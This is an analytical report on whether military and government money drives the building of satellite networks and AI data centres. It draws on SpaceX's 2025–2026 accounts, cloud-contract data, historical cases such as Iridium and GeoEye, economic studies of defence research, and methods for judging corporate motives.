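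Starshield is the clearest military case, because the government is practically its only customer, whereas Starlink's main customers are households. SpaceX does not publish Starshield's revenue, but if the estimates for NASA and the launches are about right, no more than $1.6 billion remains for Starshield, military use of Starlink and federal purchases of AI combined.

Only part of the "Enterprise & Government" revenue that SpaceX reports from its satellite network is military. The category also covers airlines, cruise companies, the tractor maker John Deere, foreign governments and Starlink's mobile phone service. It came to $4.2 billion in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that it had more than doubled in a year, to $1.8 billion a quarter. Between 2023 and 2025 it quadrupled, while everything the US government paid SpaceX, rockets included, grew by half. Most of the growth therefore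 probably came from customers other than the US government.

### Who pays for the construction

SpaceX spent $20.7 billion in 2025 on long-lived assets such as satellites and data centres, known as capital expenditure. Of that, $12.7 billion went on AI, $4.2 billion on the Starlink division and $3.8 billion on rockets. The government's $3.9 billion equalled 19% of the total, but it could have covered only a smaller share because much of it went on doing the work the government had ordered.

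Investors and lenders supplied the rest of the money. In June 2026 SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at an expected price of $135 each, or $75 billion, about 19 times what the government paid it in 2025. According to Fortune, by August SpaceX had $100 billion in cash reserves and had raised another $25 billion by selling bonds. Investors are therefore the largest source of money for the construction programme, far ahead of the government.

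SpaceX gave investors little reason to count on military customers, though they may have done so anyway. Its prospectus put the world market for Starlink's broadband service at $870 billion a year and the government part, excluding classified programmes, at $5 billion. The first number is mostly salesmanship, since SpaceX counted every household on Earth as a possible customer, but it shows which customers the company wanted investors to think about.

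Anthropic, a private company, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years to use its Colossus AI data centre in Tennessee, Semafor reports. That is $15 billion a year, nearly four times what the whole US government paid SpaceX in 2025. The defence secretary has labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so it would be an unlikely front for the Pentagon.

### The 2026 results and the Space Force awards

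SpaceX's revenue has grown so fast that its 2025 percentages are already out of date. The first-quarter figures below come from the prospectus. The second-quarter figures come from Fortune, Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), which is also the source for the third-quarter figures.

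| 2026 | Total revenue ($bn) | AI ($bn) | Starlink division ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Second quarter | 7.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Third quarter | 14.6 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 19.6 |

The AI figure for the third quarter includes the computing that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. Bret Johnsen, the company's finance chief, forecasts capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). That would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, more than 20 times the government's payments in 2025.

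SpaceX's first-quarter accounts did not give the government's share of revenue, so the share for 2026 can only be estimated. Revenue for the first nine months was $27.1 billion. If the government paid as much per month as in 2025, it supplied about 11% of that. To keep its earlier share of 20.9%, it would have had to pay $5.7 billion, far more than in all of 2025.

The government has been ordering more. *SpaceX awarded $6.45B in Space Force contracts ahead of IPO* (kamal, 2026) reported the awards on 29 May, two weeks before the share sale. One was worth $2.29 billion, according to the *Starlink Supply Chain Tracker*, so the rest total $4.16 billion. These figures are headline contract values rather than revenue.

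If SpaceX earns the full $6.45 billion evenly over three years, the awards would add about $2.2 billion a year, nearly doubling the rough estimate of its military revenue in 2025. That is a very big change for the part of SpaceX that builds military satellites, but a much smaller one for the whole company. Adding the awards to everything the government paid SpaceX in 2025 gives about $6.1 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the company's revenue at the third quarter's pace.

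SpaceX has also reportedly discussed selling computing to the Pentagon. Such a deal could matter more than the satellite awards because it would put military money into the data centres. But the Pentagon would have to spend more than $1 billion a month to match Anthropic's spending, and it has not announced anything close to that.

### What the accounts could hide

The argument that the important military money is secret applies only partly to SpaceX. Phillips's list includes intelligence agencies, so the government's one-fifth already covers secret customers, though outsiders can't tell how much each one pays. Phillips also notes that SpaceX is nearly always the prime contractor on its government work, meaning it deals with the agency directly, so little government money should be hidden in payments from other arms makers.

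SpaceX's total revenue sets a firmer limit on how much secret military money it could receive. Starlink's household customers and advertisers on X together supplied $9.1 billion in 2025, or 48% of the total, and an agency could not easily hide its payments among millions of monthly subscriptions. Secret payments would have to be in the other 52%, which also includes revenue from the airlines, cruise lines, satellite operators and phone companies that publicly use SpaceX's services. Disguising even a few billion dollars there would mean inventing some very large customers and deceiving the auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers.

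One legal loophole is a provision of the Securities Exchange Act that lets the head of a national security agency, with the president's authority, excuse a company in writing from parts of its duty to keep accurate books. President George W. Bush delegated that authority to the director of national intelligence in 2006. The provision exists to protect secrets, and companies may have used it. But each exemption lapses after a year unless the agency renews it, and a company with a large secret income would still have to explain where it got the money for expensive projects such as a satellite network.

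When a customer pays early, a company records the money as "deferred revenue" and counts it as revenue only when it does the work. SpaceX had $12.1 billion of deferred revenue at the end of 2025, mostly from rocket contracts and from satellite contracts with businesses and governments. The balance had grown by $1.9 billion during the year. If the US government supplied all of that increase, it paid SpaceX about $5.8 billion in 2025, or 28% of what customers paid in total. That is a fairer upper limit than 20.9% on the government's share of the cash that kept the company going, and it is still well below half.

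Foreign armed forces also buy Starlink, and the US government's share of revenue does not include their payments. None of their governments accounted for as much as 10% of SpaceX's revenue, or $1.9 billion, in 2025. SpaceX does not list these governments, so outsiders can't calculate how much they pay in total.

### The cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do not publish what the US government pays them, so the comparison has to start from government contract records. Denford and colleagues searched for new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and found 1,743 from September 2023 to March 2026. Obligations under these contracts totalled $7.2 billion, or about $2.8 billion a year. Their potential value, if agencies used every option and reached every ceiling, was $91.8 billion, of which the Pentagon accounted for 98.9%.

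The four companies' capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was more than $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. The government's AI obligations over two and a half years would have covered slightly more than three days of that spending, and the full potential value of the contracts would have covered 40 days. These comparisons overstate the government's role, because many of the contracts went to other firms and a contractor has to spend part of any payment on doing the work.

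The Pentagon dominates federal AI spending. Federal AI obligations rose more than tenfold between the 2024 and 2026 editions of the count, and their potential value rose twentyfold. But the federal government is such a small buyer that its contracts are a poor guide to who pays for AI. Denford and colleagues quote a forecast of $2.52 trillion for worldwide spending on AI in 2026, and the $2.8 billion in federal obligations is about a tenth of one per cent of that.

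Counting contracts by a search term can both miss AI spending and overstate it. An agency that rents ordinary cloud computing and runs AI on it may never use the term in the contract, and classified contracts do not appear in public records. The search also covered only new contracts, so it probably missed orders under agreements that the government signed before September 2023. But it picks up any contract whose description mentions AI in passing, even if most of the money goes on staff or equipment.

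The potential value is the weaker of the two totals. Less than 8% of it had become obligations by March 2026. Most of it is in agreements that price each order as it comes, and one such agreement can change the total a lot. In August 2025, for example, the Army agreed to a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years for Palantir's software.

A search for AI contracts can miss cloud contracts such as the Pentagon's 2022 deal, worth up to $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for orders under it through mid-2028. By the summer of 2024, nearly a third of the way through, the Pentagon had placed orders for roughly $1 billion. If it spends the full $9 billion, each company will receive an average of about $0.4 billion a year. The full amount equals about four days of capital expenditure by the four largest spenders.

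The intelligence agencies buy cloud services separately. The CIA chose five suppliers in 2020 for a contract that press reports valued at tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, and the NSA gave Amazon a contract worth up to $10 billion. If the CIA's contract is worth $50 billion, the three contracts together would total $69 billion over as many as 15 years, about a third of what the four big spenders spent in three months.

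The 10% rule puts an upper limit on a company's income from the government, even if some contracts are secret. Microsoft reports that no single customer supplies more than 10% of its revenue, which was $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Unless its accounts are false, the federal government therefore paid it no more than about $28 billion. The true figure is probably a small fraction of that, but the limit is enough to rule out the government as Microsoft's main source of income.

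The military's share of the data-centre boom is therefore at most a few per cent, and probably less than one per cent. In 1962, by contrast, the government bought the integrated circuit industry's entire output.

### Companies that live mostly on government money

The government share is larger at companies that sell mainly to governments, such as Palantir. The US government supplied $1.86 billion of Palantir's $4.48 billion revenue in 2025, or 41%, which is double its share at SpaceX. All governments together supplied 55% of Palantir's revenue in 2024. Some of this money was civilian, since health agencies also use the software. Even so, it is reasonable to say that Palantir exists largely on government demand.

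Palantir's sales to American businesses more than doubled in 2025, while its sales to the US government rose by 55%. If those growth rates continue, businesses will soon overtake the government as its main source of US revenue.

Satellite imaging firms depend on governments at least as heavily. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, signed ten-year contracts with three of them. Maxar's was worth up to $3.24 billion and BlackSky's up to just over $1 billion. If the agency spent up to the ceiling, BlackSky would receive an average of just over $100 million a year, compared with its total revenue of about $65 million in 2022. Planet, the third company, photographs almost all of the Earth's land every day. It sells most of its pictures to governments, although farmers and insurers were expected to be a large market for them.

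Iridium, which runs a satellite phone network, has a seven-year, $738.5 million contract to serve the Pentagon. That is about $105 million a year, or 13% of its 2024 revenue. Most of its revenue, like Starlink's, comes from people and businesses that need a connection where there is no other.

The companies that get the largest share of their revenue from government are not spending huge sums on construction. Palantir owns very little equipment and mostly runs its software in data centres that belong to cloud companies or its customers. Its capital expenditure in 2024 was about $13 million, which the four big cloud and AI companies together now spend in under ten minutes. Palantir passes some of the Pentagon's payments on to Amazon and Microsoft as rent for computing, but its entire government revenue would not pay for a tenth of a one-gigawatt data centre.

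## Whether the projects would go ahead without defence money

The Pentagon rescued at least one satellite network that private investors had abandoned, while SpaceX kept building Starlink after US regulators refused it a large subsidy. Company accounts don't show why the outcomes differed. That depends on what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe directly. The closest substitute is a case where a government buyer suddenly appeared, left or said no, although other things usually changed at the same time.

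### Iridium and the Pentagon in 2000

The American electronics company Motorola planned Iridium in the 1980s as a satellite network that would carry telephone calls from anywhere on Earth. It had cost about $5 billion by the time it opened for business in November 1998. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, the phone was the size of a brick and cost $3,000, and a call cost between $6 and $30 a minute. By then ordinary mobile phones worked in the cities where business travellers wanted to make calls. Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999.

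In April 1999 the Pentagon gave Motorola a $219 million contract for Iridium phones, pagers and airtime, according to Nextgov's *DOD out millions with Iridium* (2000). Motorola was charging Iridium $45 million a month to run the satellites, so the whole contract would have covered less than five months of that cost. Iridium stopped its commercial service in March 2000, and the bankruptcy court let it spend money on bringing the satellites down. The mobile-phone billionaire Craig McCaw had nearly agreed to invest $600 million that spring, but backed out when the stock market fell.

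One small group of investors remained, led by Dan Colussy, a retired airline executive. Before going to the banks, he got Pentagon officials to promise $36 million a year of military business if the purchase went through. On 5 December 2000 the Pentagon signed a two-year contract for $72 million. The contract covered unlimited airtime for 20,000 government users, and options could raise the total to $252 million by the end of 2007, according to the Department of Defense's *U.S. military buys airtime on Iridium satellite system* (2000). The new owners paid $25 million for the network, according to the Clinton Library, or half a cent for each dollar it had cost. FlightGlobal reported a lower price, $6.5 million.

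Motorola still refused to give up the satellites without protection against lawsuits if a piece of one fell on somebody. Colussy found a $3 billion insurance policy at Lloyd's of London, but Motorola wanted more. An obscure law allowed the defence secretary to indemnify contractors who do hazardous work, and Motorola had that indemnity by 12 December.

Iridium's costs also fell that year, to 8% of the old system's. Bankruptcy ended the interest payments on about $5 billion of debt, which had made up 40% of its costs. Boeing took over running the satellites for $3.5 million a month, and the new company rehired only 200 of the 600 staff Iridium had let go. The old Iridium had needed a million customers to break even, and the new one needed 60,000. The Pentagon's 20,000 users were a third of that number, and its $36 million a year covered 86% of Boeing's fee, where it would have covered 7% of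 Motorola's.

The Pentagon's money was decisive in keeping Iridium running in 2000, and its indemnity may have mattered as much. Much of this account comes from Colussy himself, but the dates fit and no other bidder was left. Defence money was not decisive in the 1990s, when Motorola at first turned the military away and raised billions from other sources. Iridium is good evidence that defence money can keep a commercial network in orbit, but not that commercial networks need it to get built.

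### The imagery cut of 2012

In August 2010 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps and analyses images for the US military, awarded ten-year contracts to GeoEye, which sold satellite photographs, and its main American rival, DigitalGlobe. The agency's *NGA Awards EnhancedView Commercial Imagery Contract* (2010) gives the values as $3.8 billion for GeoEye and $3.5 billion for DigitalGlobe if the agency used every option.

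The first cut, in the 2012 budget, was $50 million, slightly over 10% of what the two companies expected from the agency that year, according to Earth Imaging Journal's *DigitalGlobe, GeoEye Sweat Defense Budget Cuts* (2012). The Pentagon then proposed a much deeper cut for 2013, from $540 million to $250 million, according to industry sources cited by The Space Review.

GeoEye tried to protect itself by buying DigitalGlobe. On 4 May 2012 it made a public offer of about $792 million, Trajectory magazine's *At a Crossroads* reports. DigitalGlobe had already turned down an approach at the same price, and called GeoEye desperate. On 22 June the agency told GeoEye that it would not renew the contract in full. It also refused to contribute more than the $181 million it already owed towards GeoEye-2, a satellite then under construction, according to Connectivity Business. The agency left DigitalGlobe's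 contract unchanged. The programme had supplied about 41% of GeoEye's revenue in 2011, according to Via Satellite's *GeoEye Mulls Survival Options After Losing NGA EnhancedView Contract* (2012).

A month later, on 23 July, DigitalGlobe and GeoEye (2012) announced a merger worth about $900 million. This time DigitalGlobe was the senior partner, and its shareholders would own 64% of the new company, according to Spaceflight Now. GeoEye supplied its last images under the contract that November, TalkSatellite (2012) reports.

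The agency's decision settled which company would absorb the other, but it is less clear that GeoEye would have failed on its own. GeoEye had wanted a merger before it lost the contract, though it was already expecting cuts, and two firms with one dominant customer had good reasons to combine anyway. Congress was also resisting the cut, and GeoEye gave up its independence before anyone knew how large the cut would be. An industry observer quoted in Connectivity Business thought that by merging so early the companies had "effectively killed their lobbying potential".

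Commercial imaging survived on a smaller scale. The merged company planned to go from five satellites to three, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It finished GeoEye-2 but stored it until November 2016, when it launched the satellite under another name, more than three years late. Government money therefore affected how many satellites flew, when they launched, and who owned them.

Palantir got the same share of its revenue from the US government in 2025 as GeoEye had, but Palantir owns little equipment, while GeoEye had a half-built satellite to pay for. The bills that would fall due if a buyer left are a better guide to whether that buyer is decisive than its share of revenue.

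### NASA and SpaceX in 2008

SpaceX also came close to failing, but its government buyer was NASA, so its case concerns public money more than defence. In August 2006 NASA chose two companies to develop cargo ships for the International Space Station. It agreed to pay up to $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler as they passed milestones, but each also had to raise private money. Rocketplane Kistler could not, so NASA ended its agreement with the company in October 2007.

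SpaceX could draw on Musk's own fortune, but that money was running out. Its first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed in March 2006, March 2007 and August 2008. The fourth flight reached orbit on 28 September 2008, and on 23 December NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights. Musk has often credited NASA with saving the company. He has a reason to praise a customer, but founders rarely like to admit that they needed rescuing, and the dates fit his account.

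SpaceX had also become far easier to finance since the summer because its rocket now worked, and a venture fund had put in $20 million after the third failure. But the banking crisis that autumn made private money unusually hard to raise. NASA's support was probably decisive in December 2008, though it might not have been two years earlier or later. The Pentagon played a smaller part. DARPA and the Air Force had placed only small orders, for early flights of the small Falcon 1 rocket.

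In June 2010, Iridium hired SpaceX to launch its second generation of satellites for $492 million, then the largest commercial launch contract on record. Iridium was a private company, so its payments counted as commercial revenue in SpaceX's accounts. But Iridium still existed only because the Pentagon had stepped in ten years earlier. Defence money can reach a project through a private customer in this way without appearing in any accounts. There has to be a limit to how far back such support is traced, though, because nearly every technology company has benefited from the Pentagon if one goes back far enough.

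### The order of events at Starlink

Starlink's history is well documented, apart from the classified part.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk announces the network; Google and Fidelity invest $1 billion in SpaceX |
| February 2018 | SpaceX launches two test satellites |
| December 2018 | The Air Force agrees to pay about $28 million for tests of military use |
| May 2019 | SpaceX launches the first 60 working satellites |
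| July–October 2020 | Trial service begins, then public sales |
| October 2020 | The Pentagon orders four missile-tracking satellites for $149 million |
| December 2020 | SpaceX provisionally wins a rural broadband subsidy of $885.5 million over ten years |
| 2021 | A US intelligence agency reportedly signs a $1.8 billion contract for spy satellites |
| August 2022 | The regulator refuses the subsidy |
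| December 2022 | SpaceX announces Starshield; Starlink passes one million subscribers |
| September 2023 | The Space Force signs its first Starshield contract, worth up to $70 million |

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, refused the subsidy. It doubted that Starlink could deliver the speeds SpaceX had promised, and objected that each household would have to buy a $600 dish. It confirmed the refusal in December 2023, with two of its five members dissenting. SpaceX kept launching satellites anyway. It had launched about 3,000 for Starlink when the commission first refused. By March 2026 it had more than 9,600 in orbit and 10.3 million subscribers, according to SpaceX (2026).

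Starlink evidently did not need the subsidy, but the refusal is weak evidence on whether such projects would go ahead without defence money. SpaceX had already built most of the early network, so the refusal cannot show whether public money influenced the decision to start. The subsidy was also modest, at $89 million a year, and had nothing to do with defence. Other money was arriving at the same time. Investors put about $2 billion into SpaceX during 2022, and Russia's invasion that February made Starlink a military necessity for Ukraine and an attractive purchase for other governments.

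The order of events is better evidence. Private capital came first, then the satellites, then paying households, and then the Starshield name. The Pentagon was interested before Starlink had any customers, but its early payments were small. In 2021 Musk estimated that the network would need $5 billion to $10 billion before it paid for itself. The Air Force tests and the four tracking satellites together came to $177 million, less than 4% of the lower figure, and most of that was for the tracking satellites, which were separate from Starlink.

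The spy-satellite contract is harder to dismiss. If the reports are right, SpaceX signed it when Starlink was still losing money, and it was worth between 18% and 36% of Musk's estimate. It may well have eased SpaceX's finances in the following years. But by then SpaceX had a working service and many willing investors, so it probably could have carried on without the contract.

SpaceX told investors in 2026 that it had raised only $9 billion from selling new shares to build its rocket and satellite businesses. That figure leaves out money from customers. From 2023 to 2025 alone, the US government paid SpaceX about $9.9 billion. Most of this bought launches and other services that cost money to provide, so the two sums are not equivalent. But steady government work surely helped to pay for factories and engineers that Starlink also used. Starlink depends on the Falcon 9 rocket too, which SpaceX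 developed partly with NASA's milestone payments.

On the public record, defence money was not decisive for Starlink, though NASA money may have been, indirectly. Starshield is different because its only real customer is the government. Even there, the Pentagon bought an adaptation of a network that private investors had already paid to develop.

### Defence research and private research

These four cases are a small sample, and all involve satellites or rockets. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) looks across many firms to test whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research when the government funds more of it. Company spending can rise, which economists call crowding in, when a government contract pays for a laboratory that also serves civilian products and so makes some marginal projects worth doing. It can fall, which they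 call crowding out, when the contract ties up scarce engineers or pays for work the company would have done anyway.

Moretti and colleagues used data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and on about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour industries that are already thriving, or ones in trouble, so a simple comparison would mislead. The economists therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on the prospects of any one industry. They predicted how much each industry would receive from its national budget, given its usual share. For example, US defence research spending rose by a third after the attacks of September 2001, and aerospace gets far more of that money than textiles. If private research in aerospace then grew faster than it otherwise would have, the defence money is the likely cause.

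There is evidence that government research money leads companies to spend more of their own on research. When government research money for an industry rose by 10%, companies in that industry spent about 5% more of their own money the following year. Among individual French firms, a 10% rise in a firm's government research money was followed by a 1.2% rise in its own spending, but that estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. The industry figure may be larger because one firm's research also prompts its rivals to do more.

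The 5% amounts to different sums in different industries. On average, companies spend far more on research than the government gives them, so it comes to about $6 of private money for each extra public dollar. In American aerospace, where the government paid for nearly half of research, it comes to 64 cents. Moretti and colleagues calculate that without the $3 billion of defence research money in 2002, aerospace companies would have spent $1.9 billion less of their own money on research, out of $5.3 billion. On that estimate, almost two-thirds of the companies' own research would have gone ahead, even in an industry as military as aerospace.

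Moretti and colleagues estimate that defence research raises private research across the US economy by $85 billion. That estimate is shaky because it assumes that a pattern found in ordinary rises and falls of the budget would hold if the budget fell to zero, which has never happened. Companies may also have been responding to the prospect of selling more aircraft rather than to the research money. Moretti and colleagues found that other kinds of military spending did not have the same effect, but they could not fully rule out this explanation.

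A federal research contract often comes with an unwritten promise that a company that does well will get the production order without competing for it. In *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) matched $4.2 trillion of contracts from all federal agencies to publicly traded US companies. Firms that won research contracts spent more of their own money on scientific research, apparently to improve their chances of getting the production order.

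The effect was concentrated in large firms that both do research and make the product, and limited to the early stages of research. It has weakened over time because the government has increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts. The Pentagon's other transaction agreements are an exception, because they can still lead straight from a prototype to a production order. The results don't cover SpaceX, which had no publicly traded shares before June 2026, and are of little use for judging data centres, where most of the money goes on buildings and chips.

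### Start-ups just above and just below the line

A small award is more likely to determine the future of a start-up than that of Lockheed. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared how much two kinds of award from the Air Force's share of the small-business research programme helped the winners. Traditionally the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

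The method relies on how the Air Force picks winners. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the Air Force funds proposals in order of rank until the money runs out. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues had data on 21,365 proposals from 2003 to 2019. They concentrated on 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

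Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital by 12 percentage points, when only about 7% of the firms in the sample attracted any. It also raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract outside the programme by 11 points and the chance of a patent by 9. Winning a conventional award had none of these effects and only made the firm more likely to win another award of the same kind. Howell and colleagues think investors respond to open awards because they signal that a very large customer is interested in a product the firm was already developing for civilians.

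This is the best evidence that a little defence money can bring in much more private money, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version, Howell and colleagues (2022) put the effect on venture capital at 5.4 percentage points. The later version follows the firms for longer and leaves out previous winners, which may explain some of the difference. The results are most reliable for firms near the cutoff for winning. Venture funds may also have backed winners instead of losers, in which case total investment would hardly change. Two of the four researchers had ties to the Pentagon. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research.

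### Chinese police contracts and facial recognition

The closest study of AI companies covers Chinese firms in an earlier period of the technology. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether government contracts helped facial-recognition firms develop commercial products. These firms needed huge numbers of pictures of faces to train their software, and the Chinese police had them. A firm that sold the police a recognition system could get access to street-camera video and use what it learned in a product for shops.

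Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 such firms and linked them to contracts that Chinese governments signed between 2013 and 2019. They counted the software each firm registered with the industry ministry. To separate the value of the data from the other benefits of a contract, they compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with many cameras per person to those whose first came from an area with few. Before those contracts, software releases had grown at similar rates in both groups.

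Over the next three years, firms in areas with many cameras released about two more commercial products than firms in areas with few, an increase of 20% on their output before the contract. They also released about three more products for governments. So the police work did not crowd out the civilian work. Firms in areas with few cameras also released more commercial software after their contracts, but the increase was smaller.

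The study counts products, not sales, and the researchers sorted the products by customer with a neural network. The network agreed with human judgement only 72% of the time, although stricter settings gave much the same results. The contracts were also for policing, not defence. The larger difficulty is applying the result to the present, because facial recognition in the 2010s depended on data that the state held and companies could not easily get elsewhere. The largest AI models today learn mostly from text, images and computer code that companies collect themselves, and the armed forces have much less to offer them.

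The idea behind the result may still hold elsewhere. A contract can bring a company something more valuable than the payment, such as data in China, credibility with investors under the Air Force programme, or an indemnity for Iridium. The military's share of revenue does not include these benefits.

### From the average to one company

None of the four studies can show whether defence money was decisive for a particular company. Suppose that Northlight, the invented satellite company, wins an open award from the Air Force and later raises venture capital. In Howell and colleagues' sample, about 7 firms in 100 attracted venture capital, and an award added about 12 more per 100. If those 7 are a fair guide to what would have happened without the award, and if winning never puts investors off, then about 19 winners in 100 raise venture capital, 12 of them because of the award. The probability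 that the award was decisive for Northlight is therefore roughly three in five, but no statistical method can show whether Northlight is one of the 12.

Even those odds apply only to a typical firm. Howell and colleagues cite Anduril as a success. It won an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million of military contracts by the end of 2023. But venture capitalists were already backing Anduril when it won, and one of its founders, Palmer Luckey, had sold a virtual-reality company to Facebook for about $2 billion. It would very probably have raised further money without a small research award, though the award may have helped it win its first Pentagon customers.

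The average also comes from firms unlike those behind the largest projects. The studies cover small first-time applicants, listed companies doing early research, French firms and Chinese software makers, none of which resembles Microsoft or Amazon building a $25 billion data centre. To judge whether such a company would have gone ahead without defence money, one would need the forecasts its directors saw before they approved the spending, such as IBM's sales forecast for its 650 computer. In the earlier example of a $10 billion network, the contract was decisive only within a narrow range of expected commercial revenue. Usually only a company's managers know whether it falls within such a range, and sometimes they don't know either.

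A project does not depend on a customer if another would take its place on similar terms. Iridium had no other customer to replace the Pentagon in December 2000. Microsoft says that demand still exceeds supply, and if that is right, it could rent the Pentagon's ordinary cloud capacity to other customers within weeks. If demand for AI collapsed, however, a buyer with a long contract and no risk of bankruptcy could matter a great deal. The argument also fails for a data centre built to hold secret files, which other customers could not use.

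## How to judge a company's stated motives against its conduct

Outsiders rarely see the forecasts that would settle whether a project needed defence money. They can sometimes see what a company did when its military and commercial interests conflicted, and that is usually the best public evidence of which interest its managers put first. The two interests usually favour the same decisions. A company that sells satellite internet to both farmers and the Air Force earns more by launching more satellites, so the launches alone don't help distinguish its motives.

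### Several people with several reasons

A company's "motive" is shorthand for the reasons of the people who could have approved or stopped a decision, such as directors, a founder with most of the votes, lenders, and sometimes employees who threaten to leave.

Suppose the five directors of Northlight, the invented satellite company, vote on its second network. Two vote for it because they expect a profit, a retired general votes for it because the armed forces need better radar images, and the other two vote against. Without the general's military reason, the network would have lost by three votes to two, so that motive was decisive. The hope of profit was also decisive, because the network would have lost without it too. Proving that a project needed its military supporters therefore doesn't show that it was mainly military.

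A useful way to judge a company's motives is to ask what its decision-makers would give up. Here, a company is "mainly military" if the people who run it would usually sacrifice commercial profit for a military purpose when they could not have both, and "mainly commercial" if they would usually do the opposite. On this definition, a choice tests a company's motives only if the company has to give something up.

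Judging a company's motives also requires knowing who controls it. Elon Musk was due to have about 82.4% of the votes at SpaceX after its share sale, so his aims count for far more there than any other director's. Semafor reports that he will receive another billion shares if SpaceX puts a million-person colony on Mars. This is somewhat better evidence of his ambitions than a speech about Mars, because the company has committed itself in a legal document. Still, the promise costs the other shareholders nothing unless the colony exists.

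American courts have a test for mixed motives. A company that claims the government punished it for its speech must first show that the speech was a substantial factor in the decision. The government must then show that it would have made the same decision anyway. Judge Rita Lin applied this test to the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and stressed that showing it could have made the same decision is not enough. The same distinction applies to companies' motives. SpaceX could have built Starlink for military reasons, but that does not show that it would have built the network without households to sell to.

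### What it costs to mislead

Evidence of motive is stronger when it would have been risky to fake. By that standard, a listed company's accounts and prospectus are the strongest evidence. People who buy newly issued shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares over an important false statement in the prospectus, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Each of the 23 banks listed on the cover of SpaceX's prospectus therefore had a reason to check its contents. Accounts are good evidence of who paid for a project, but not of why the company built it.

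Risk warnings are weaker evidence of a company's motives than the rest of its prospectus, because they show what its lawyers thought possible rather than what its managers plan. The 1995 law that shields forecasts does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so a company going public relies on court rulings that protect it if it specifically warned investors about what later went wrong. Adding a warning therefore costs almost nothing compared with the possible cost of leaving one out. SpaceX, for example, warned investors about solar flares, attacks on its satellites and the possibility that a market for carrying cargo to the Moon will never develop.

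Almost every government contractor warns that agencies may cancel contracts, so that warning helps very little in judging any one of them. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* separates this kind of boilerplate from the many risks that SpaceX described as specific to itself. Those risks are more informative because someone had to write them for this company in particular. Warnings about a company's own future choices, such as whose satellites go on the next rocket, are more informative still, because managers control those choices but not hazards such as solar flares.

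Signed contracts rank second. A company that breaks a contract may have to pay damages, so it has a good reason not to sign terms that it doesn't intend to honour. But outsiders often have trouble obtaining contracts. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for the records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Press releases are a poor substitute because they tend to leave out the less flattering terms.

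Engineering choices are the next best evidence after contracts. Equipment costs money and adds weight to a satellite. If Northlight fits an encrypted link that only the military needs, and carries less fuel to offset the weight, the satellite will have a shorter working life for every customer. Northlight will have given up commercial value to serve a military buyer. This evidence is weaker than a contract because a design often suits several purposes, and because a rich enough sponsor can pay for a misleading one, as the CIA did with its mining ship.

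The order of events is easy to check and hard to change afterwards, but it is better at ruling out explanations than at proving them. A contract signed in 2023 cannot have paid for satellites launched in 2019. However, the expectation of a contract can influence a company years before it is signed, and companies can choose when to announce things.

Interviews and lobbying are the weakest evidence of motive, because an executive can describe the company's purpose in almost any way with few consequences. The same executive may talk about shoppers to investors and about China to officials, and comparing the two accounts is often more useful than studying either alone. A remark that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Robert Noyce, for example, had nothing to gain by admitting that military prices had subsidised Fairchild's civilian chips.

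Private emails have no fixed place in this ranking. They are often franker than public statements, but people who expect a lawsuit choose their words carefully.

### Comparing two explanations

One way to combine different kinds of evidence is to use Bayes's rule, which is based on how likely each fact would be if each explanation were true. The calculation requires only counting imaginary companies.

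In a hypothetical group of 1,000 mainly military and 1,000 mainly commercial technology companies, 95% of the military companies win a defence contract at some point, and so do 80% of the commercial ones, because the Pentagon buys from nearly everyone. Of the 1,750 companies with a contract, 950, or 54%, are mainly military. A newspaper report that a company from this group has won a defence contract should therefore raise a reader's estimate that it is mainly military from 50% to 54%.

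Suppose 10% of mainly military companies and 40% of commercial ones reserve the right to put their own projects ahead of government work. Among 1,000 companies of each kind, 100 military and 400 commercial ones would reserve that right. Learning only that a company reserves it would therefore lower the probability that the company is mainly military from 50% to 20%.

| What you learn about the company | Mainly military companies | Mainly commercial companies | Chance that it is mainly military |
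|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| It has a defence contract | 950 | 800 | 54% |
| It has no defence contract | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| It reserves the right to put its own projects first | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| It has a contract and reserves the right | 95 | 320 | 23% |

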